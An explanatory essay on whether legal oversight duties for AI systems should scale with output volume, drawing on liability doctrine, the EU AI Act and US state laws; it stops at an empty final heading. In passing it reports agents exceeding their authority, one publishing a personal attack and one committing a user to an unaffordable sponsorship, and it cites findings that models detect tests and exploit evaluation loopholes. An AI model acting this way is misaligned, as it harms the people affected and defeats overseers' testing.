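# Should oversight obligations scale with how much an AI system produces?

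## Three ways to set the duty: per output, per deployment or by total expected harm

An oversight obligation is a legal duty to test, monitor, review, report on or be able to stop an AI system. The duty can be set in three ways. It can apply to each output, meaning one thing the system produces that can do harm by itself, such as an answer, a decision or an action. It can apply to each deployment, meaning one AI system that one organisation puts into use for a stated purpose. Or it can depend on the total harm the system is likely to cause over a year. The choice has little practical effect for a system that makes a few decisions a day, but the three rules require quite different things of a system that makes millions, because even a very small error rate then means many injuries.

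The question is older than AI agents. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) define scale as the relation between the amount of an activity and its costs and benefits, and regard it as the reason for most technology regulation. They add that closer attention to scale can also show that an activity needs less regulation.

ChatGPT shows how a small rate can produce a large count. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied that share to roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week. The share of messages with such signs was smaller, at 0.05%, even though OpenAI also counted implicit signs there. Possible signs of psychosis or mania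 appeared among 0.07% of weekly users, or some 560,000 people.

These are counts of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT harmed. Estimating the number harmed would require knowing the share of conversations in which a reply made matters worse, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. OpenAI estimates that a model update cut the rate of replies falling short of its own guidelines by 65%, but doesn't give the original rate. It also reports that the new model complied with the guidelines in 91% of a set of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 77% for its predecessor. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would be a mistake, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being likely to draw bad replies and warned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

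Even the count of people in distress is uncertain, because a detection system that finds most of the real cases will also raise false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test for that disease is right 99% of the time, then among a million people it will find 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag about 10,000 who are healthy.

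OpenAI's later posts on the subject, *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), give no newer share. Meanwhile, the number of weekly users has grown. It was above 900 million in February, and Salesforce (2026), a business software company that works with OpenAI, put it at more than 1.2 billion in December. If the share from October 2025 still held, it would amount to about 1.8 million people a week, but both the users and the methods of measurement may have changed since.

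### What the law can require

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, to issue refunds and change customer accounts. The agent closes the wrong account, and a customer loses $2,000. Whether the customer can recover the money depends on which liability rule applies.

A duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing in that duty. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes negligence as the general default in American law. The customer would have to show that the retailer, or the developer of the agent, did not act as a reasonable person would have, and that this failure caused the loss. One test of what is reasonable is the Hand formula, under which a precaution is required when it costs less than the expected harm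 it prevents. Under strict liability, the customer would only have to show that the agent caused the loss, however careful the retailer and the developer were.

A single wrong action is poor evidence of negligence. An agent that errs once in 100,000 actions may be very well built and will still occasionally close the wrong account. Herbosch points out that a victim often cannot tell whether the harm came from substandard development or from the errors that remain in a system that performs very well. To tell these apart, a court needs the system's error rate, which has to be measured over many actions.

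A rule must also settle who owes the duty. Herbosch argues that the developer is usually best placed to reduce the risk, because it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. But a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool knowing its error rate also bears some responsibility, and the same reasoning would apply to a retailer that knows how often its agent errs. The retailer answers for what its own agent does, while a developer that sells the agent to a thousand retailers has a larger volume to consider, because it must think about the actions of all their agents.

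Negligence and strict liability determine who pays after an injury. They influence a company's conduct beforehand only through its own calculation of costs. Herbosch observes that a firm may skip a safety measure if it expects liability claims to cost less. An oversight obligation applies from the start. If the law requires the retailer to keep records of what its agent does, a regulator can act against it for keeping none, even if no customer has lost money.

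### Volume, error rate and loss

Three quantities are enough to describe the retailer's position. Volume, written N, is the number of outputs in a period. The error rate, p, is the probability that one output causes harm. L is the average loss per harmful output. Multiplied together they give the total expected harm:

total expected harm = N × p × L

"Expected" has its statistical sense here: the average over many such periods, which may differ from what happens in any one of them.

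Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the agent's actions causes harm, with an average loss of $2,000. (These figures are illustrative.) The expected loss is then two cents per action, and the total depends on the number of actions.

| Actions a year (N) | Expected harmful actions (N × p) | Total expected harm (N × p × L) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | $200 |
| 10 million | 100 | $200,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | $20 million |

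At 10,000 actions a year, the agent acts about 27 times a day, and one employee could review everything it does. It takes a harmful action once in ten years on average, and the chance of at least one in any given year is a little under 10%. At 10 million actions a year, it acts about every three seconds and harms a customer about twice a week. At 1 billion, it acts about 32 times a second and harms about 27 customers a day. At both of these higher volumes it is a high-throughput agent, meaning that it acts by itself more often than people could check each action.

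The yearly number of errors also becomes more predictable as volume grows. If errors are independent, 95% of years will see between about 80 and 120 of them at 10 million actions, and between about 9,800 and 10,200 at 1 billion. A retailer with 10,000 actions a year may go for years without learning that its agent makes this kind of mistake. A retailer with a billion can forecast how many customers will be injured to within a few per cent, but not which ones.

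The multiplication assumes that p and L stay the same as N rises. McKenna and Hartzog describe a looser relation, in which the total of a given kind of harm is some function of the number of instances, not necessarily a linear one. They also describe cases in which more of an activity brings new kinds of harm, which multiplying the old ones would not reveal. Their observation about manipulative interface design, however, fits the two cents well. The harm can look negligible for each user, and its nature becomes clear only across all of them.

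### How much current agents produce

Agents much like the retailer's are already in use. In June Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy the customer-service company Fin for about $3.6 billion, and described an agent that resolves complex customer queries from start to finish by chat, email, phone and other channels. In December Salesforce and OpenAI announced a product that lets employees change customer records from inside ChatGPT, subject to the existing permissions and approvals in Salesforce's software. OpenAI's agents can run there around the clock.

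EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports Salesforce's own count of 7.2 billion tasks done by its AI agents and features in a single quarter, or roughly 900 a second. Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026) calls the measure "Agentic Work Units" and gives a figure of 4 billion for the previous quarter, which would mean growth of 80% in three months.

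The 7.2 billion figure needs some care as a value for N because it is a total for a supplier, not for any one company that uses the agents. Some of the tasks Salesforce counts may also be incapable of hurting anyone, and so would not be outputs as defined above. The total also depends on what one decides to count, and Salesforce restated the earlier quarter's figure before making the comparison. Still, the figure suggests that a billion actions a year is quite ordinary for a large developer.

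### Five things that can grow with volume

The question of whether oversight obligations should scale includes at least five smaller questions, and lawmakers may answer yes to some and no to others.

Volume may decide whether a duty applies at all. A statute can set a threshold number of users, units or outputs above which extra duties begin. If the threshold is 1 million actions a year, a retailer with 10,000 actions has no extra duties. Retailers with 10 million and 1 billion actions both have them, and the threshold by itself does not distinguish between the two.

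Where a duty applies, it may require stronger precautions at larger scale. A regulator might accept one round of testing from the smallest retailer, but require the largest to also test each kind of account change separately and be able to halt the agent within minutes. Stronger precautions need not add work for each output. For example, the model update that OpenAI described in October 2025 was a single change that applied to every conversation with the model.

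How much to inspect is a separate question. A rule to check 1% of actions would require 100, 100,000 and 10 million checks a year at the three volumes in the table. A rule to check 5,000 actions would require the same work from all three retailers, although for the smallest it would cover half of everything the agent does. People do inspect every case in some settings. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to alert if the adult appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. Automated monitoring flags conversations, and trained people review every alert before it goes out, in under an hour if possible. The reviewers' work grows with the number of flagged conversations and so, other things being equal, with the number of people who sign up.

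Reports may be due on a fixed schedule or after each event. A yearly requirement would produce one report a year from each retailer, whatever its volume. A duty to report every harmful action would produce about one report in ten years from the smallest retailer, two a week from the one with 10 million actions, and 27 a day from the largest. With that many reports, the regulator would also need to consider who reads them.

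Finally, the total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose that one faulty instruction in the agent's software causes all 10,000 harmful actions in a year, and that the statute sets a fine of $1,000 per violation. The retailer pays $1,000 if the faulty instruction is the violation, but $10 million if each harmful action is one.

### The three positions

On the per-output view, the law should set the same standard of care for every output, whether the agent produces ten thousand or a billion. A company with more outputs has to meet that standard more often.

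On the per-deployment view, the duty applies to one organisation's use of an AI system for a stated purpose. The organisation must test the system, monitor it and be able to stop it, to a standard that depends on the purpose and its dangers, not on the number of outputs.

On the total-harm view, the duty should scale with N × p × L, where N is the number of outputs, p is the error rate and L is the average loss per error. An organisation must do more as that product rises, whichever factor causes the rise.

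## The case for the same duty on every output

The main argument for a duty on every output is that an injured person has a claim of their own, whatever the system did for everyone else. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes two such people. One, a software maintainer who decides which changes go into a shared program, reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had responded to the rejection of its code by writing and publishing a personal attack. The agent's operator reportedly had not read the post before it went out. The other asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay it, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

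The maintainer's complaint would be just as valid if the agent had published a thousand harmless posts that week. Courts already treat human defendants this way, so a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee cannot answer the claim with a list of successful operations. Yao notes that under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system also cannot rely on the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

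Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues on moral grounds for keeping the victim's claim separate from the interests of others. Some scholars want victims to have to prove that a company was careless, partly because the public learns from what they uncover. Ramakrishnan replies that this would "conscript a meritorious plaintiff into the service of the other people". But Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may sometimes refuse compensation where liability would suppress an activity that benefits many.

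The same duty on every output would give customers of large and small producers equal protection. A customer who loses $2,000 because an agent closed the wrong account is no better off if the retailer's agent acts only 10,000 times a year. If the law required less care of small retailers, their customers would bear a greater risk in each transaction, and a large retailer could lighten its duty by dividing one agent's work among ten subsidiaries. A per-output duty would remove that advantage. It would hold every producer to the same definition of failure, but it need not require a person to check every action, which would be very expensive at high volume.

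### How liability grows under a constant duty

Under a per-output duty, liability still grows with volume if the injurer pays for every harmful output. It equals the total expected harm, which ran from $200 a year for the smallest of the three example retailers to $20 million for the largest. Suppose a better test before release would halve the error rate for a one-time cost of $50,000. In the first year, the test would save the three retailers $100, $100,000 and $10 million. The smallest would skip it and the other two would buy it, although all three owe their customers the same duty and no regulator has set a threshold.

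Making people pay for every harm they cause also affects their activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity they do rather than how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the choice negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any harm on those extra miles, so they would have a reason to take the short route. Similarly, a retailer that must pay two cents in expected harm for each action will weigh that expense before having its agent review every account nightly instead of weekly.

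This argument depends on strict liability. Under negligence, a careful retailer pays nothing for the errors that remain, so its total liability no longer rises with volume. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in frontier AI development partly because courts applying negligence examine a developer's precautions and, in Weil's view, cannot treat the decision to release a dangerous model as negligent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find the release itself careless if too much risk remained.

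Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability more generally, because AI developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring. Suppose a user asks for code that has many innocent uses and one harmful one. A developer that must pay for any harm to third parties has a strong incentive to refuse, even when the user is probably innocent. A general subsidy for AI development would not change that incentive, because the developer would receive it whether or not it supplied the code. The objection is weaker in the retailer's case, because its agent's errors are not misuse by strangers and it can recover the two cents through its prices.

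Strict liability works less well when losses could exceed a developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%. Moving to the advanced programme would avert $1 billion of expected harm for an extra $40 million. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the move would reduce its expected losses by only $25 million, which is less than the move costs. Negligence gives it a further reason to move, because a developer that took more care may escape liability altogether. For an agent that acts a billion times a year, the catastrophe could consist of one fault repeated across many small outputs.

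### Driverless cars and Waymo's record

Lawyers working on driverless cars have already had to choose between judging a single event and judging a whole record. Mark Geistfeld, in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), would judge a manufacturer by the performance of its entire fleet. The same software drives every car of a given type, so the fleet's record shows much more than one crash does about how well the manufacturer designed that software. Philip Koopman and William Widen would instead hold the automated driver to the standard of a careful human in each crash. If a careful person would have stopped for the pedestrian, the manufacturer would be liable for the injury, even if its cars are safer than human drivers on average.

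The two sides can agree on every fact about a fleet and still disagree about whether an injured pedestrian should be compensated. Under Geistfeld's approach, the pedestrian may lose a claim because the fleet spared other people, even if an attentive human driver would have avoided the collision. Under Koopman and Widen's, a manufacturer whose cars prevent many crashes still pays for the unusual ones they cause.

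In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reported that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On those figures, Waymo would easily meet a fleet standard that asks only for better-than-human driving. Under the crash-by-crash standard, it would still face claims, but probably not ruinous ones. For every 100 injury crashes that the human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had 18. If Waymo were at fault in all 18, and the injuries were similar, it would still owe no more than the human drivers unless they were at fault in fewer than 18 of their 100.

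In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, no collisions or injuries resulted, so the incidents did not change its injury record or give anyone a crash to sue over. But a careful human driver would be unlikely to try to drive around the police, and regulators responded to this particular conduct before it had hurt anyone.

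There is good reason for the freeway ban, because an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence about a situation as rare as a closed freeway, where a single mistake at high speed could kill several people. But the ban may also lead to more injuries, since some passengers will now travel with human drivers. That will happen if Waymo's advantage holds on freeways too, and the overall figure of 82% doesn't show whether it does. A state can reasonably use the fleet's record, broken down by type of road, to decide where the cars may drive, while still letting the victim of each crash bring a claim under the careful-driver standard.

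### When one bad output is enough for a jury

A victim who must prove negligence usually has little evidence beyond the output itself. The developer holds the data and much of the expertise. Ramakrishnan adds that many outside specialists used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to the models. Expert witnesses may therefore be hard to find.

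Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule. When a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the victim's case should go to a jury, which may find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A malfunction could be behaviour that would amount to a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would qualify under either definition. An agent that closes the wrong account could qualify only under the second, and might not if customers know that such mistakes occasionally happen.

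The rule has precedents. In product cases, many American states accept a clear malfunction as evidence of a defect, an approach related to manufacturers' strict liability for flaws in single units. In negligence law, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the jury may but need not draw that inference, and the developer can answer with evidence of its tests and safeguards. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. In both versions, a single output is enough to get the victim to trial, but the developer's general conduct can still decide the outcome.

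One drawback is that victims who don't have to prove fault have less reason to investigate it. Ramakrishnan thinks they will still investigate because they could win punitive damages, and points to the early lawsuits against OpenAI. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

High volume also weakens the inference from a malfunction to carelessness. Suppose that a careful developer's agent malfunctions egregiously once in 10 million actions, and a careless developer's once in 100,000. At 10,000 actions a year, the careful developer has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any malfunction that year, and the careless one nearly 10%, so a malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness. At 1 billion actions a year, the careful developer should expect 100 malfunctions and the careless one 10,000. Both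 are practically certain to produce a victim, so a single victim in court is almost no evidence of which kind of developer is on trial. The number of malfunctions would be strong evidence if the court also knew the number of actions. For high-throughput agents, the malfunction rule therefore needs a duty to keep and disclose both counts. Without that duty, the rule becomes close to strict liability for any large developer that cannot persuade a jury it was careful.

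### *Walters v. OpenAI*

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in a Georgia court, concerned a single false output. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl doubted this and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, but Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

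The court considered both the single statement and the developer's general precautions, for different purposes. It decided whether the output was defamatory by considering how this particular reader would have understood the text. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court found a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary for fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce made-up information before and had read warnings that it might do so again. The lawsuit was also too recent to be in that version of ChatGPT's training data.

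Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order, in which the court examined OpenAI's procedures to decide whether the company was at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued that releasing a system known to make things up was itself negligent. The court answered that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care could then protect the developer. It also accepted unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent such errors. Proving negligence would not have been enough in any case, because Walters was a public figure and had to prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

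The claim also failed because there were no damages. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters admitted in testimony that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

*Walters* is weak authority because it is one state trial court's ruling against a plaintiff who had lost nothing. But its reasoning about fault shows that when negligence is the standard for a per-output duty, a claim over one sentence becomes an inquiry into how the company builds and tests its system. The victim loses if the company's general precautions were good enough. Goldman also sees a problem with measuring those precautions against industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets that practice, while smaller developers without its resources may fall short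 of it. Large and small producers may therefore have very different chances of passing the same formal test.

### Penalties that multiply

The main objection to counting every output is that fixed penalties per violation can add up to absurd totals. The best-known example is *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, in which a jury found that ViSalus, a marketing company, had made 1,850,440 unlawful telemarketing calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets the recipient of such a call recover their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater. At $500 per call, the company owed $925,220,000. The trial judge declined to reduce the sum, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that ViSalus called the decision "a corporate death sentence".

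On appeal, ViSalus accepted that $500 for one call was constitutional but argued that the total was not. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the total could be unconstitutional even if the amount per call was not. Due process forbids damages that are "wholly disproportioned" to the offence and "obviously unreasonable", a test the Supreme Court set in a 1919 case about railway fares. The appeals court reasoned that damages meant to compensate and deter can become mere punishment when multiplied enough times. It also observed that modern technology lets a company incur vast damages "with the push of a button", which is even more true of an AI agent.

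The court sent the case back without ruling that $925 million was too much. It told the trial judge to weigh factors including the amount for each victim, the total, how persistent and blameworthy the violations were, and awards in similar cases. It stressed that a total would fail the test "only very rarely" where the amount per violation was lawful, because Congress could have capped the total and had not. High volume does not clearly help the defendant, because in the railway case the Supreme Court treated the "numberless opportunities for committing the offense" as a reason to allow a stiff penalty.

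The Supreme Court declined to hear ViSalus's case in 2023. *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* (Klotz, 2024) reports that in February 2024 the trial judge put off the constitutional question and ordered that class members first be invited to claim their money. The judge thought that if 15% or fewer did so, the amount claimed would be unlikely to raise a constitutional concern, and some or all of the rest might go back to ViSalus. Klotz points out that the judge never explained why 15% of the award, about $139 million, would be acceptable.

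For AI agents, much depends on whether the violation is an occasional error or happens every time. In the table, the retailer faces a $500 penalty in both situations. In the last column, every action breaks the law, perhaps because the agent never gives customers a notice required by statute.

| Actions a year | Actual losses from harmful actions | $500 per harmful action | $500 per action |
|---|---|---|---|
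| 10,000 | $200 | $50 | $5 million |
| 10 million | $200,000 | $50,000 | $5 billion |
| 1 billion | $20 million | $5 million | $500 billion |

When the $500 penalty applies only to harmful actions, it totals less than the losses, which average $2,000. The total becomes absurd only when the penalty applies to a breach that occurs in every output and costs each customer almost nothing. ViSalus was in that position, since the plaintiffs could not quantify any loss from the calls.

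Defenders of fixed penalties reply that the company knew the penalty in advance. Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, argued that ViSalus made its calls even though the statute set out the penalty for each one. This is a fair answer to a company that chose to make 1.85 million calls, but it is less convincing when one unnoticed software fault caused all the violations.

A legislature can also cap total liability. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of the federal debt collection statute, which limits damages in a class action to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. But a cap removes the link between volume and liability that made the per-output rule attractive. With a $500 penalty and a $500,000 cap, a company reaches the limit at 1,000 violations and pays nothing for any after that.

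Actual damages avoid both problems, because they rise with the harm. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024) describes a case in which the measures gave very different totals. A jury found that the seller of a drink called Joint Juice had marketed it deceptively, and put the actual damages at $1.49 million, or roughly $9 a sale. New York law allowed $550 a sale, which would have come to $91 million. The trial judge awarded $50 a sale, $8.3 million in all, and the Ninth Circuit told the judge to reconsider the award under the ViSalus test. But a court has to be able to measure actual damages, and the harm from an unwanted phone call is hard to price. A fixed sum spares each victim from having to do so.

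Most companies facing such totals would rather settle with the whole class. Fox Rothschild's *A Decade of Litigation* (2026) reports that in the settlement with Comodo, another company that made prerecorded calls, 1,266 of 12,757 class members submitted valid claims. They received an average of $596 each, compared with $14 to $160 in comparable cases, and no class member objected. The payments to claimants totaled about $755,000, whereas $500 for just one call to each class member would have come to $6.4 million.

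Settlement lets the company survive, but it weakens the argument that liability already accounts for volume. About a tenth of the Comodo class claimed, which the court considered far above the median for class actions. If only a tenth of the largest retailer's injured customers collected, the retailer would pay $2 million a year for $20 million of harm and would have no financial reason to spend $5 million on a precaution that prevented all of it. The retailer could close much of the gap between payment and harm by crediting the accounts of customers it knows its agent has harmed, without waiting for them to claim.

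## The case for one duty per deployed system

If an AI agent closes one customer's account by mistake and wrongly refuses another a refund, both errors come from the same design and the same decision to deploy it. A per-deployment duty applies to that design and that decision. The claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a single false summary, but the court also examined how OpenAI built and tested its model. A per-deployment duty would require a company to examine these things itself, before its system hurt anyone.

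### One design behind every output

A retailer with a thousand clerks depends on the judgement of each one. One clerk may be careless with account numbers when the others are not, and retraining that clerk does nothing for the rest. An AI agent's mistakes are more uniform. If it confuses customers who share a surname, it will tend to do so wherever such customers turn up, but a single correction can remove the fault everywhere. Many of the best precautions are therefore choices the developer makes before release. Herbosch notes that most erroneous outputs stem from training, which is why American law usually treats them as design defects.

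Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, extends this reasoning to errors that nobody could have predicted individually. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer may argue that this chain of events was unforeseeable. Abungu replies that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, so courts deciding whether the developer owed a duty should consider only whether this general kind of injury was foreseeable. The proposal covers personal injury under American negligence law, and courts would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless.

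The choice of how freely an agent may act also applies to the whole deployment. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, with responsibility moving from the user to the developer as the level rises. The proposal is modelled on Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. A retailer's agent that suggests refunds for an employee to approve would be near the bottom of the scale, and one that closes accounts on its own would be much higher. The number of actions an agent takes each year doesn't affect its level.

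The other main argument is that the most severe harms may need only one output. Two agents can have the same total expected harm even if one acts far more often than the other. The largest retailer's agent takes a billion actions a year and causes $20 million of harm in small losses. Another agent adjusts the controls of a chemical plant ten times a year, and each adjustment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. (These figures, too, are illustrative.) Its expected harm is also $20 million a year (10 × 0.001 × $2 billion).

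The retailer can learn about its agent's errors from the first week's complaints. The plant has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without an accident. With an agent ten times safer, the chance would be 99%, so ten years without an accident would be weak evidence of which agent the plant had. The plant's operator must therefore take precautions before the first adjustment, based on what the agent can do. With only ten adjustments a year, an engineer can also approve each one.

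This case for early precautions assumes that developers can find the dangers before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The error rate also depends on where a company uses the system. An agent that rarely fails at a retailer with tidy customer records may often fail at one with duplicate accounts. A per-deployment duty therefore has to last as long as the system is in use.

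### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act largely follows the per-deployment view. It separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its intended use, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. High-risk systems are either part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or intended for uses listed in Annex III, in areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

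A company that uses AI to rank 40 job applicants a year has a high-risk system, while a retailer whose agent issues a billion refunds a year probably does not, because ordinary customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Such a threshold could be a maximum error rate, which would be the same for 10,000 decisions as for a billion.

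Under the Act, the provider must build the system so that people can monitor it, override its outputs and stop it safely. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the Act sets no general ratio of human reviewers to outputs.

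The one clear exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

After release, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to find out whether it needs correction. These duties can involve more work as the system's output grows, even though the volume of output does not trigger them.

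| Duty | What the Act requires | If outputs rise tenfold at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Meet thresholds suited to the purpose | Little extra work |
| Record-keeping | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | About ten times as many records, which software creates |
| General human oversight | Let competent people monitor, override and stop the system | Depends on the measures chosen |
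| Biometric matches | Have two people confirm each match before acting on it | About ten times as many checks |
| Serious incidents | Report each one | About ten times as many reports |

The split between provider and deployer also avoids some duplication. Suppose a developer sells one agent for a high-risk use to 1,000 companies, and it takes 10,000 actions a year at each. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, each company sees a harmful action about once in ten years, while all 1,000 together see 100 a year. Only the developer can recognise a pattern, and only if the companies pass on what they find. The Act requires deployers to monitor their systems and to inform providers of risks and serious incidents.

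None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so Europe has no record of how well they work. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and National Law Review (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them entered into force six days before that, on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains in its recitals that late technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

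### General-purpose models and the number of users

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has too many uses for the Act to classify it by just one. The Act instead places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception.

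The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, unlike those for high-risk systems.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for that decision. Five describe the model itself:

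- its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets
- the quality or size of its training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- its results in evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use

The other two are counts of customers. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. EU law on online services also counts users, but there the count determines which services face the strictest duties.

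User counts are a poor measure of volume. If 10,000 businesses each send a model 100 requests a year, the model meets the presumption with a million outputs, but one retailer whose agent takes a billion actions counts as a single business user. Annex XIII also affects only whether the extra duties apply. Once the Commission has designated a model, the list of duties is the same for 10,000 business users as for a million.

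Still, the drafters evidently did not think capability alone was enough. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's "reach" and to harm that can spread "at scale". Wide use is therefore one reason for stricter duties, even in a law that follows the per-deployment view.

### Compute and revenue in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most advanced models, and all three states' laws use training compute and revenue as triggers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. These developers must publish a report with each new model of this kind and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for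 managing catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A disaster at a chemical plant could meet that threshold, but a billion small errors that cost $20 million in total would not.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier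 developers, beginning in 2028.

None of the three laws bases its duties on the number of outputs. A developer above both thresholds has the same basic duties whether it has ten customers or a hundred million. A company that trains a smaller model has none of those duties, even if the model handles billions of refunds. Unlike the $500 penalties in the ViSalus telemarketing case, the fines don't multiply with ordinary use, because the typical violation is a failure to publish or report something.

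Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can measure it before release, when nobody knows how many people will use the model. But it is becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. One of these lets a model do more computation each time it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out.

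Revenue mainly measures what a company can afford. It also indirectly reflects how much the company's models produce, since a developer that charges for use earns more as customers use its models more. This link is weak for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere or gives its model away.

### Misconduct in a few test runs

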